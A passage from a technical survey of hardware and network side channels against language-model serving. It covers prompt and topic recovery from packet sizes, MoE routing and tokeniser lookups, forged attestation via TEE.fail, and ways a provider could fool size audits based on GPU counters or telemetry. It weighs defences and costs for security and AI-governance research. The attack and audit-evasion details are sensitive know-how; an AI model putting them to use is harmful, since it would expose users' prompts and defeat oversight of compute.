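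This is a good estimate of what the choices contain, but a co-tenant like the one in *MoEcho* couldn't use it on a prompt, because the co-tenant sees only totals during prefill. A host could use it in a distributed system, where several parties each run some of the model's layers. The host sees the choices for its own layers directly, though Nuriyev and Kulp didn't test how much text a subset of layers would reveal. They also suggest that power or radio measurements might show which experts are active, but they made no such measurements. This could be easiest when each expert has its own GPU, because the attacker would only need to detect which GPU is busy.

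Nuriyev and Kulp propose remedies including dummy computation, some randomness in the routing, and regularly changing which expert has which number. They didn't measure how these would affect the model's performance. In their tests, replacing some of the observed choices with random ones made the reconstruction worse but didn't stop it.

### The sizes of encrypted packets

The remaining leak comes from packet sizes, so it would exist even if the GPU took the same time over every token. TLS, the usual encryption on the web, hides the content of a message but adds only a constant to its length. A service that streams one token per packet therefore reveals the length of every token to anyone watching the network, such as an internet provider or another person on the same Wi-Fi.

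Cloudflare, which runs network services and hosts language models, gives an example from its own service. In an answer about Portugal, the first packet had a length of 95 and contained "Port", and the second had a length of 93 and contained "ug". Subtracting 91 from each length gives the number of letters in that packet.

In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), researchers at Ben-Gurion University trained a language model to turn a sequence of token lengths into plausible sentences. They reported that under ideal conditions they could reconstruct 29% of an AI assistant's responses and infer the topic of 55%. Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied a lot with other prompts and models. The attacker also cannot check whether a plausible sentence is the right one. Cloudflare's fix was to add a text field of random length to every packet.

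McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tried to identify only the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They used classifiers to pick out the money laundering questions from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. For 17 of the models, the best classifier's average precision was above 97%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

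Most of this came from packet sizes. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave 100% and timing alone at most 64%. But for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's servers put about 18 tokens into each packet, which hides the individual lengths, and timing revealed more (83%) than size (79%). The timing reflects the GPU's work, the server's software and the state of the network, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

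The paper's most alarming claim is about mass surveillance. If one conversation in 10,000 is about the target topic, an eavesdropper could supposedly find 5% to 20% of these conversations on 17 of the models with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms at all. This is an extrapolation from a much smaller test. For several models the projected precision falls from 100% straight to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to find half of the target conversations. That is the number one would get from a single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of those collected:

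0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10,000/2,340) ≈ 10.5%.

So "100%" seems to mean that no false alarm happened to occur in a sample of this size, and that a single one would have made most of the eavesdropper's alerts wrong. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about these projections. But an eavesdropper could make mistakes less likely by watching the same person over many conversations.

McDonald and Bar Or began informing providers of the attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. The published results all date from before these fixes. OpenAI and Microsoft, like Cloudflare, chose random padding. In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, padding reduced the attack's average precision only from 97.5% to 92.9%, though McDonald and Bar Or think this is probably enough to make the attack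 impractical for now. Sending five tokens per packet had a similar effect on OpenAI's version of the model and worked much better on most of the other models they tested. Adding fake packets also helped, but doubled or tripled the traffic.

Padding doesn't change when packets leave the server, so an eavesdropper can still measure the timing pattern that speculative decoding produces. To close both leaks, a provider has to control the packets' timing as well as their size.

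## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A defence can change who shares the hardware, how precisely an observer can measure, how much the work varies, which values the chip handles, or how far its emissions travel. No single change stops all the attacks described so far.

### Separate hardware

A customer with a whole GPU shares no SMs, L2 cache or scheduler with anyone else, but may pay for idle capacity. If the customer's model would fit into one of an H100's seven MIG partitions, they still pay for all seven. Partitions are cheaper but less certain to isolate customers from each other. *PAGE404* (2026), a paper on breaking GPU isolation through page migration, cites another 2026 attack, *Migraine*, which uses contention over page faults to spy on MIG partitions.

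Separate GPUs in one server still use the same host memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, exploited this with an ordinary account and without performance counters. Their spy program runs on one GPU, repeatedly reads its own data in host memory, and times the reads. When the victim's GPU writes to host memory, the writes pass through the same memory controller and slow the spy's reads.

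The delay depends mainly on how many pages (blocks of memory) the victim accesses. At 4 GB/s, spreading the writes over a large region instead of a small one slowed the spy's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, probably because the server has to look up each page's address in tables that are also in host memory. When the researchers switched off this address translation, the signal disappeared.

The spy could use the length of the slow periods to rank a language model's answers by length almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99). It could also tell whether the model had refused a request, if the model keeps its refusals short, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955, where guessing gives 0.5. But the attack requires the victim to write to host memory continuously, as a model does when it doesn't fit on its GPU. A production serving system with short bursts of traffic leaked too little to detect,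 and the complete attack failed on about a third of new victim processes.

Putting the two customers on different memory controllers reduced the delay from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one nanosecond. In the test, this meant putting them on different processor sockets, so the researchers' two-socket server could serve only two customers this way, even though it has six GPUs.

### Blurred measurements

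Rounding readings, or limiting how often programs can take them, removes detail. When Naghibijouybari and colleagues rounded readings of free memory to 8 MB, their attack on web pages nearly stopped working. The rounding does little harm to programs that need to know how much memory is free, since the reading would be wrong by at most 8 MB. NVIDIA goes further and restricts counters to administrators, which deprives developers of a useful tool.

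Rounding works badly against an attacker who can add up many small effects. If a GPU's clock ticked only once per microsecond, a delay of 80 nanoseconds on one read would usually be invisible, but the same delay on 1,000 reads in a row would add up to 80 microseconds. A coarse clock would therefore slow Song's spy down without stopping it.

### Uniform work

Timing reveals nothing if every request takes the same time and moves the same amount of data, but then every request has to take as long and move as much data as the most demanding one. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a 50-token refusal takes at least 0.21 seconds and a 500-token answer takes 2.1 seconds. To make them look alike, the GPU would have to do ten times as much work for each refusal.

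Partial versions, such as the fake network packets McDonald and Bar Or tested, add less overhead. Song and colleagues evened out the number of host pages the victim touched, after which even an attacker who adapted to the defence could do no better than guess.

Uniform timing does not protect weights against the correlation attacks. The network in BarraCUDA already performed the same operations in every run, and the attack used the values those operations processed.

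### Hidden values

Masking splits a secret value into random parts. To multiply a secret weight w by an input x, the chip picks a new random number r for each run and calculates

wx = (w − r)x + rx.

Masking splits a weight w into a random number r and the remainder w − r, and multiplies the input by each part separately. If the integers wrap around at a fixed number of bits and every value of r is equally likely, neither part alone reveals anything about w, so a correlation attack on either product fails. Floating-point numbers are harder to mask because they don't wrap around. Activation functions are also difficult, because applying one to each part and adding the results generally gives the wrong answer.

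Mohammadi and colleagues say masking increases latency and moderately increases power use, but they give no figures. As a rough estimate for the example model, if the GPU stored both parts of each weight, it would have to read 28 GB per decode step instead of 14 GB, which would take 8.4 ms instead of 4.2 ms. Generating 7 billion new random numbers would take additional time.

Masking can also fail if the attacker combines the signal recorded while the chip handles w − r with the signal recorded while it handles r. Horvath and colleagues borrowed this higher-order technique for *Kraken*. It needs more traces because it also combines the noise from both signals.

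Shuffling randomises the order of the calculations. If a chip shuffles the nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter, each weight appears at the expected moment in only one run in nine. The correlation falls to a ninth, so the attacker needs 81 times as many traces. However, an attacker who adds up the signal from all nine moments always includes the right one, and needs only about nine times as many traces as without shuffling. For BarraCUDA's attack on the Orin Nano, that would raise the average from 300,000 traces to 2.7 million, which is still fewer than the attack needed for the hardest weights. Shuffling thousands of products would protect the weights better, but would break up the long, regular memory reads that make a GPU fast.

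### Blocked emissions

A metal enclosure weakens radio waves, and a filter on the power line smooths out quick changes in current. Mohammadi and colleagues say both are expensive but barely reduce speed.

If an enclosure made the signal ten times weaker, an antenna 50 cm away would receive about as much as one 5 metres from an unshielded card, because signal strength is roughly inversely proportional to distance. At 5 metres, ModelSpy still labelled most time steps correctly. An ordinary building protects even less, since a concrete wall barely affected the attack.

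A power filter has to let the average power through. Smoothing over 10 ms would hide individual layers, but Chaudhuri and colleagues recognised model families from readings taken much more than 10 ms apart.

Engineers can also add a circuit that switches at random to mask the signal with noise. The circuit uses extra power all the time, and an attacker can still average the noise away, though doubling the noise means the attacker needs about four times as many traces.

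### Confidential computing on a GPU

These defences depend on a trustworthy operator. Confidential computing is for customers who don't trust the operator. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with keys the host doesn't have. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

NVIDIA's confidential mode, available on the H100 and later chips, extends this protection to the GPU. On the B200, the mode encrypts data that crosses the PCIe link, the commands that launch kernels, and traffic between GPUs over NVLink (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

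Published accounts differ on whether the GPU's own memory (HBM) is encrypted. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential language-model services, describes it as encrypted. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that the weights are stored there as plaintext behind access controls, because encrypting them would slow down every read. The second account is probably right, as it relies on a separate technical study of NVIDIA's mode.

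The customer checks the machine through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of its identity and the software it is running. The CPU's statement contains a hash of the virtual machine's software, and the GPU's statement covers its firmware and settings. In *OpenPcc*, the virtual machine also creates an encryption key, and the CPU's statement includes a hash that depends on this key. If an impostor substitutes another key, the hash does not match and the customer's software does not send the prompt.

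Confidential mode also restricts measurement. According to Asad and Grunseid, NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Systems still starts, but it stops recording kernels so that protected data can't leak. This also prevents an auditor from getting those records from the profiler. The mode deliberately makes CUDA events, the usual way to time a kernel, unreliable, so software that times several versions of a kernel may not pick the fastest.

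However, the GPU's global timer, which Song's spy used as its clock, still works. Confidential mode doesn't change how the GPU calculates or increase its energy use, so a meter on the power cable should record nearly the same trace as before.

The slowdown depends heavily on the software:

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
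| Inference with a mixture-of-experts model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |
| Inference on one GPU, software as shipped | 35% to 39% |

On a single GPU, confidential mode slows programs mainly by making each kernel launch take longer, 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a test program with 181 launches per decode step, the step went from 2.6 to 6.4 ms. The slower launches account for about 2.2 ms of the increase, so something else must add to the delay. When the program recorded the whole step in advance and launched it as a unit, the step took 2.6 ms even in confidential mode. In training, the slowdown comes from encrypting the data that GPUs exchange.

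Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that benefits if reported overheads are low. But *OpenPcc* reports similar overheads for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100. The median delay before the first token rose by 6.7%, and decode slowed by 3.8%, including the time taken by the system's own checks.

### The CPU beside the GPU

NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks and side channels from confidential mode's guarantees. Intel likewise excludes leaks through caches and other shared parts of the processor from TDX's guarantees. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used such leaks to recover users' prompts from a confidential virtual machine.

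The leak is in tokenisation, the step that turns text into tokens before the model processes it. The tokeniser looks up pieces of the prompt in a table, so the addresses it reads depend on the text. The host can't read the virtual machine's memory, but it still manages that memory, and can follow the lookups:

1. The host blocks access to the pages that hold the table.
2. When the tokeniser reads a blocked page, the virtual machine stops and the host learns which page it was.
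3. A page holds about 60 entries, so the host checks which 64-byte pieces of the page are in the CPU's cache. This usually narrows the choice to one or a few entries.
4. The host unblocks the page, lets the virtual machine continue, and waits for the next lookup.

The attacker first sends thousands of their own prompts to locate the table's entries. This takes about six hours, and the attacker must repeat it whenever the victim's program restarts.

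Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack on 500 one-sentence questions, each observed once, and used another language model to clean up the results. They recovered 287 questions perfectly from Llama 3.2 and 316 from Gemma 3. The average similarity to the original text was 91.5% for Llama and 94.2% for Gemma. From longer texts with made-up personal details, they recovered complete credit card details in 79.2% of cases with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma.

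Both models ran entirely on the CPU in these tests. Hornetz and colleagues argue that moving the model to a GPU wouldn't prevent the attack, because tokenisation normally stays on the CPU. Their argument is convincing, since the attack never observes the model itself. It's less clear how well the attack would work on a busy server. The test machine had a single core, whereas a commercial service may tokenise many prompts at once.

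The proposed fix is a table whose lookups all produce the same pattern of memory accesses. Each lookup took between 53 and 369 times as long as in an ordinary table, but still only microseconds per token. At 5 microseconds per token, the lookups for a 2,000-token prompt would take 10 ms, compared with at least 28 ms for prefill on the example model. The host could still count the lookups and estimate the prompt's length.

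### Forged attestation

An attacker who can open the server can break the attestation. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device called an interposer, placed between the CPU and its memory, to record all the traffic. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The recorded data is encrypted, but SC Media explains that Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker can therefore see when a value repeats. The researchers used this to extract secret keys, including the keys the CPU uses to sign its attestation.

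An attacker with such a key can sign false statements. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that the researchers forged a TDX statement with nonsensical software measurements, and that it passed at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing and let an attacker run AI workloads with no protection. A customer who relied on the attestation would send prompts or weights to a machine whose operator could read them.

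The attack worked without breaking the GPU's own hardware, because the GPU's protection depends on a trustworthy CPU. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel has taken the same position. Later designs have the same gap. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), which uses TDX and the H100 to attest properties of large models, also treats interposers and swapped GPUs as out of scope.

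### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM, by Jain and colleagues, is for a company that trusts its own server software but not the hardware around it. It loads layers in random order, scatters the weights over non-adjacent 2 MB pages, and fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic. An attacker can still copy the GPU's memory or record the PCIe link, but will find it hard to reassemble the weights.

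The researchers rebuilt an 11 GB piece of a Llama model from a memory copy in about eight hours without this protection, but couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in that time with it. Those 64 MB cover 32 pages, which can be in 32! (about 3 × 10³⁵) different orders. The researchers emulated the attack on the PCIe link in software and tested it on a small two-class network. The protection reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, the level of guessing.

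Loading takes about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, or 15 seconds for the example model, and scattering the pages takes another 1.5 to 3 seconds. The researchers measured no slowdown during inference unless they rearranged the pages often.

The memory test is weaker than it looks because the attacker only tried different page orders. If the victim had fine-tuned an open model, an attacker could match each page to the public weights, because most of the million weights on a page would probably still resemble the originals. The example model fills about 7,000 pages, so comparing each one with every page-sized block of the public weights would take around 49 million comparisons, which a computer can do easily.

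Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who control the host's operating system, hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or firmware. They also leave out timing attacks, power measurements, leaks when a GPU switches between programs, and data left behind in memory.

### Choosing by the attacker's access

| Observer | Defence that fits | Main cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
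| Remote user | A separate prompt cache for each customer, and padded packets sent at a fixed rate | Part of the speed gained from caching and speculative decoding | Total length, unless the service pads that too |
| Co-tenant | A whole GPU and a separate memory controller for each customer | Idle hardware | Contention elsewhere in the server |
| Privileged operator | Confidential computing, with a tokeniser whose lookups all look alike | A few percent for well-tuned inference, 10% to 13% for training | Power draw, and other data-dependent work on the CPU |
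| Person near the machine | Locked rooms and shielding, plus masking for devices outside a data centre | Guards and metal; with masking, at least twice the decode time | Average power, and anything an insider can reach |

The last two rows often describe the same party. An operator who owns the building also holds the keys, so locks won't stop them from opening a server and attaching an interposer. A customer's most practical protection against such an operator is to have someone else guard the hardware.

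## Can performance counters show how large a model was run?

A company that sells access to a large language model could save money by secretly answering some requests with a smaller one. Its customers see only the text, so they might want evidence that the model had at least, say, 7 billion parameters. A regulator might instead want evidence that a company ran no model above a certain size. In both cases the company will probably refuse to hand over the weights.

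Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Wave*, propose to check such claims with performance counters. An attacker can use counters to identify someone else's model, and the same dependence on the sizes of the matrices makes them useful to an auditor. The paper's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, shows the main steps:

1. The auditor runs the model under the profiler Nsight Compute and saves the counters for each kernel. According to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Wave uses 24 counters per kernel.
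2. A script processes the raw readings. The most informative ones describe matrix multiplications, including how many operations each kernel performed and how many bytes it loaded.
3. A solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a set of conditions, checks which transformer dimensions could have produced these readings.

### From bytes loaded to hidden size

Three of the four attention matrices in a transformer layer turn each token into a query, a key and a value. Software often runs these three projections as one kernel. If the hidden size D (the number of values that represent a token) is 4,096 and each weight takes 2 bytes, the three matrices hold

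3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes ≈ 101 MB.

When the model decodes for a single user, the kernel needs each of these weights once, and the token itself adds only 8 KB. An auditor who counts B bytes can work backwards:

D ≤ √(B/6).

For 101 MB, this gives D = 4,096. D could be smaller if the kernel loaded some weights twice, but not larger, because the kernel would have had to load more bytes. Because D depends on the square root of the byte count, a 5% error in the count changes D by only about 2.5%.

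The number of operations gives a second equation. For a batch of n tokens, the kernel performs 6nD² operations, or about 101 million for one token in this example. sept-usc includes an RTX 5080 experiment that records how operation counts change with a Llama model's hidden size and number of layers. In theory, doubling the hidden size quadruples the operations in this kernel. Doubling the number of layers makes the kernel run twice as many times, with the same number of operations in each run, so an auditor can tell a wide model from a deep one.

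Models of different sizes can produce the same byte and operation counts. Suppose the kernel loads 101 MB and performs 201 million operations. The model could have a hidden size of 4,096 with 16-bit weights and two users, or a hidden size of about 5,793 with 8-bit weights and one user, in which case its matrices have twice as many weights. Designers prefer round numbers such as 5,760, a multiple of 128, which would give readings within about 1% of these. The auditor therefore has to know either the batch size or the number format. Sending a test prompt while nobody else is using the model would fix the batch size at one.

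The estimate can also be wrong because many models make the key and value matrices smaller than the query matrix. If each is a quarter of its size, the three matrices hold 50 MB instead of 101 MB, and the formula above gives a hidden size of 2,896 instead of 4,096. The fourth attention matrix usually still has D × D weights, or 34 MB here, so measuring its kernel can give the correct hidden size.

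### What caching and batching change

As data moves to the arithmetic units, a profiler can count the bytes that come from HBM, that the L2 cache supplies, or that the SMs request, and the three counts can be very different.

Measuring memory traffic at HBM can make a model look smaller than it is. With a hidden size of 1,024, the query, key and value matrices take up 6.3 MB, which fits in an H100's 50 MB L2 cache. If they are still in the cache from an earlier run, the kernel loads almost nothing from HBM. The larger example's matrices take up 101 MB and don't fit, and in normal decoding about 13 GB of other weights pass through the cache before the kernel needs those matrices again.

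Counting the bytes requested by the SMs can make a model look too large, especially during prefill. If a kernel divides a 2,000-token prompt into tiles of 128 tokens, it needs 16 rows of tiles, and each row uses the whole weight matrix. The SMs therefore request 16 × 101 MB, or 1.6 GB. Putting that total into the formula gives a hidden size of 16,384, four times the real one.

Decoding avoids this as long as the batch fits into one row of tiles. sept-usc's tests of minimum size generate two tokens, one by prefill and one by decode, and use only the decode step for verification. Adding users to a decode step multiplies the operations but barely changes the number of bytes. With 32 users, the example kernel performs 3.2 billion operations but still loads its 101 MB of weights only once. A single user would need that many operations at a hidden size of about 23,000.

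### Searching for a counterexample

The solver searches for a counterexample to the operator's claim. If the operator claims that its model has at least M parameters, the solver looks for a smaller model that fits the readings. If it finds one, the readings don't support the claim. For a claim of at most M parameters, it looks for a larger model.

In a simplified version of the 7-billion-parameter example, the auditor sees a pattern that repeats 32 times, once per layer: a kernel that loads 101 MB, one that loads 34 MB and three that load 90 MB each. If the byte counts can be off by 5%, the models that fit have between 6.15 and 6.80 billion weights in their layers. The true number is 6.48 billion.

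A claim that the model has at least 6 billion weights passes, because no smaller model fits the readings. A claim of at least 8 billion fails because the actual model is smaller than that. A claim of at least 6.4 billion is true but also fails, because a model with 6.2 billion weights would fit the readings too. An honest operator would therefore have to claim a minimum below the model's actual size.

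The count also misses some parameters. The table that converts tokens into numbers contains another 131 million parameters, but a decode step reads only one row of it per token. For a mixture-of-experts model, the readings leave out the inactive experts, so the minimum size they support would be much smaller than the advertised size.

### Tests at three quarters and five quarters of the true size

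sept-usc provides data for several configurations of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, three families of language models, on two consumer cards (the RTX 4090 and 5080) and the H100. The tests set the claimed limit at 0.75 or 1.25 times the model's actual size:

| Claim | Limit, relative to actual size | True? | Expected result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least this large | 0.75 | Yes | No smaller model fits |
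| At least this large | 1.25 | No | A smaller model fits |
| At most this large | 0.75 | No | A larger model fits |
| At most this large | 1.25 | Yes | No larger model fits |

The repository's instructions define a false positive as a counterexample to a true claim, and a false negative as a failure to find a counterexample to a false one. They don't give the rate of either error.

Even a perfect score would show only that the method can detect a difference of about a quarter. A provider that promised a model with 7 billion parameters but ran one with 6 billion would be claiming 1.17 times the actual size, a smaller difference than any tested.

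Rahman and Tajdari write that Wave identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy, but they describe its task as separating families of inference workloads, which differs from the tasks in the table. A method could tell Llama from Qwen and still misjudge the size of both, or judge their sizes correctly and confuse the two families. These percentages therefore don't show how reliably Wave could check a size limit.

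The result also applies only to the model that ran under the profiler. A provider could run the large model, throw away its answer and send the customer one from a small model. This would cost more than running the large model alone, so doing it on every request would save no money, but it could work if the auditor checks only a few. The counters also can't show whether the weights are any good, since a matrix of random numbers takes as many bytes as a trained one.

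### An operator who splits the layers

An operator who wants to stay under a size limit could split the large matrices. A 1,024 × 4,096 matrix can become four 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which give the same result when the software joins their outputs. The profiler then records four kernels that load 2.1 MB each instead of one that loads 8.4 MB. An auditor who assumed each kernel was a complete layer would infer a much smaller hidden size.

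sept-usc tested this on a small model with a hidden size of 1,024, a feed-forward width of 4,096 and a batch of four. Its script randomly splits attention and feed-forward layers into smaller matrix operations. The data covers 14 cases: one with no splits, three with every layer split, and ten with between one and five split layers. As in the other tests, the claimed maximum is 0.75 or 1.25 times the actual size.

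Splitting is a weak disguise in principle because the four small kernels together still load 8.4 MB of weights and perform the same number of operations. A solver that allows several kernels to belong to one layer can add up their totals. The auditor also has to know where each step begins and ends, because two decode steps of a small model can load as many bytes as one step of a model twice its size.

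Fourteen cases of one small model don't cover much of what an operator could try. For example, the operator could store the weights in a compressed form and expand them on the chip, which would reduce the bytes loaded but not the number of operations. The operator could also keep some of the model on other GPUs. If eight GPUs share each matrix equally, the query, key and value kernel on each loads 12.6 MB instead of 101 MB, so an auditor who saw only one GPU would underestimate the model's size.

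### Why profiling slows a model down

Nsight Compute collects many counters by *replay*, running the same kernel several times and counting different events in each pass. Before each new pass, it restores any memory the kernel changed, so the kernel starts with the same data. If a chip could count four of Wave's 24 quantities at once, each kernel would have to run six times.

By default, the profiler also empties the caches before each pass to make the passes comparable. Otherwise, the second pass would read some of its data from the cache and load fewer bytes from HBM than the first. Emptying the caches also helps a check like Wave's, because even a small model then has to load its weights from HBM. But it can make the counts differ from those in normal use.

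Replay works well for a matrix multiplication, which does the same work every time. It can fail for a kernel that exchanges data with another GPU. If the profiler repeats the kernel on one GPU while the other has continued to later work, the kernel may wait forever for a response. Large models that run on several GPUs need many such exchanges, so profiling them requires a different form of replay that repeats longer stretches of the program on all the GPUs together.

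Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, so the model takes 13 to 54 times as long as usual. A 500-token answer from the 7-billion-parameter example would take between 27 seconds and almost two minutes instead of 2.1 seconds. sept-usc provides scripts that measure the overhead with a single timing measurement and again with Wave's full set of counters. The difference shows how much of the overhead comes from collecting more counters, but the instructions don't include the results.

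A slowdown of this size is plausible even without many passes. The query, key and value kernel takes about 30 microseconds to read its 101 MB on an H100. A decode step has 160 large multiplication kernels like this one, five in each of 32 layers. If the profiler took just 1 millisecond per kernel to prepare, save and restore, these kernels alone would add 160 ms to the usual 4.2 ms, an overhead of about 3,800%.

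No commercial service could profile every request with this much slowdown (Rahman and Tajdari instead use general telemetry sampled once a second). Spot checks would be practical, because profiling one decode step in 1,000 would add only 5.3% to the total running time, even at the higher figure.

But a provider would easily notice a spot check, because its software would detect the model running many times slower. It could answer ordinary requests with a small model and switch to the large one whenever the profiler starts. Running the profiler also requires administrator's rights, which on a provider's own machine normally belong to the provider. Such checks depend on protected ways of reading the chip, which don't exist yet (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*).

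### Comparing a run with a trusted recording

An auditor who has already approved a model could skip the equations and check whether later runs look the same. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to detect attacks on GPU programs. It assumes that the attacker is an outsider who exploits a bug in a program or disturbs it from another program. It also assumes that the program's owner is honest and reads the counters of their own kernels, and that nobody can tamper with those readings.

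The owner first records the program's counters during trusted runs to use as a reference. ShadowScope compares runs kernel by kernel because, over a single long recording, small delays add up until the two traces no longer line up. To find the boundaries, the owner inserts a tiny marker kernel before and after each real one. The marker performs an atomic compare-and-swap, which changes a value in memory only if it still equals an expected value. Ordinary kernels rarely use this operation, so a spike in its counter marks a boundary.

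On a Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU with 80 SMs, the monitor counts instructions, loads, stores and these compare-and-swap operations on every SM, so each reading contains 320 numbers. It takes readings while the kernel runs, without replaying it, and can therefore use only counters that the chip can read together. The V100's generation of GPUs offers 82 events, but some have one value per SM and others have one per group of five SMs, and the researchers found that they could combine only events with the same number of values.

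For each kernel, the software shifts the new trace against the reference to find the best alignment. It accepts the segment if the correlation is above 0.8 and raises an alarm after four rejections in a row. Almusaddar and colleagues tested this with 100 normal recordings and 100 recordings under attack for each program:

| Attack | GPU | Attacks detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
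| Redirecting a program through a buffer overflow | Tesla V100 | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping layers of a neural network | Tesla V100 | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing down memory | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |

These are averages over four to seven programs per attack. The second row is the most relevant to model size, because a provider could also skip layers to save money. The recording of a normal run of CifarNet, a small image-recognition network, shows eight kernels, and the second is missing under attack. ShadowScope detected every attack on AlexNet and SqueezeNet, but only 92% of those on CifarNet and 89% of those on ResNet-50.

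At a false-positive rate of 2%, a service that ran its model 10,000 times a day would get about 200 false alarms a day. The monitor did worst on a sorting program, where it flagged 25% of normal runs. That program's kernels finish so quickly that the monitor gets fewer than 20 readings from each. A language model's 30-microsecond kernels would probably give it even fewer.

Other programs on the GPU also disturb the readings. Recordings of AlexNet running alone had an average similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. The average fell to 0.95 when other copies of AlexNet ran at the same time, and to 0.90 when the other program was a simple one that adds lists of numbers. Almusaddar and colleagues consider 0.90 still high but warn that it could lead to more false alarms.

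In ShadowScope+, a proposed hardware version, each SM collects its own readings and a new unit on the chip compares them with the reference. The reported average slowdown is 4.6%, far less than replay causes, but a manufacturer would have to build the unit into its GPUs.

If an auditor compares a run with a trusted recording of the approved model, an operator who used a smaller model would have to match the recording kernel by kernel, which is harder than matching a few totals. But the auditor needs a new recording after every software update that changes the kernels, and perhaps for every batch size. The markers are also much less useful if the operator is the suspect, since the operator could place the same markers around different kernels.

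### Detecting covert mining

Detecting covert cryptocurrency mining, where somebody uses a computer to earn cryptocurrency without the owner's permission, is an older and easier use of counters. Mining software repeats the same short calculation with slightly different inputs for as long as it runs, so the machine's counters rise at an unusually steady rate. The task is easier because the owner only needs to recognise a type of program and doesn't have to work out the size of anything.

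In a 2019 study described by Rahman and Tajdari, Gangwal and colleagues trained two standard kinds of classifier on hardware performance counters to find such miners. They expected that miners could avoid detection by limiting their activity, but that this would reduce their profit.

A provider that passes off a small model as a large one would face a similar slowdown if the auditor checked every decode step, because loading 14 GB of dummy data takes as long as loading 14 GB of real weights. If the auditor made only spot checks that the provider could anticipate, the provider would need to load the dummy data only while the profiler was running.

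## Can routine GPU telemetry tell training from inference?

Some proposals for regulating AI would restrict the training of large models and leave inference mostly alone, so enforcers need to know which of the two a GPU is doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, lists possible rules that would require developers to report large training runs, get approval for them, or forgo the most dangerous ones. He focuses on training because anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them undetected and run them on consumer GPUs.

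From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would take about 20,000 H100s almost five months at 40% of their full speed.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider agreements that would require states to check each other's data centres for undeclared work. They warn that one of their six layers of verification, which relies on functions built into the chips, still has unsolved technical problems. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) suggest that cloud providers could check what customers say they are running by using the power and utilisation data that providers already collect to maintain their machines.

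### Earlier classifiers

Data-centre engineers were classifying workloads before regulators took an interest. Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) published monitoring logs from a research cluster in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* to help others improve scheduling, predict failures and find violations of the cluster's policies. The GPU part of the cluster had 224 machines with two V100s each (*Developing a Series of AI Challenges*, 2022). *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a labelled part of the logs, with 3,430 jobs and more than 17,000 recordings from individual GPUs.

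Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on this data distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Other classifiers did about as well on different high-performance computing workloads, some using only power readings. But recognising an architecture is a different task from separating training from inference, and Heim and colleagues doubted that the results would carry over to commercial data centres. The researchers had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if an error can mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Kimpson (2026) points out in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that the power studies also assumed that nobody was trying to hide anything.

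### Nine signals, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier could recognise disguised training. They read nine NVML signals once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, SM clock speed, memory clock speed, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Unlike Wave's per-kernel counters, these readings don't noticeably slow the GPU. The study assumes the readings are genuine, but according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters.

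The data comes from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idling. The runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each.

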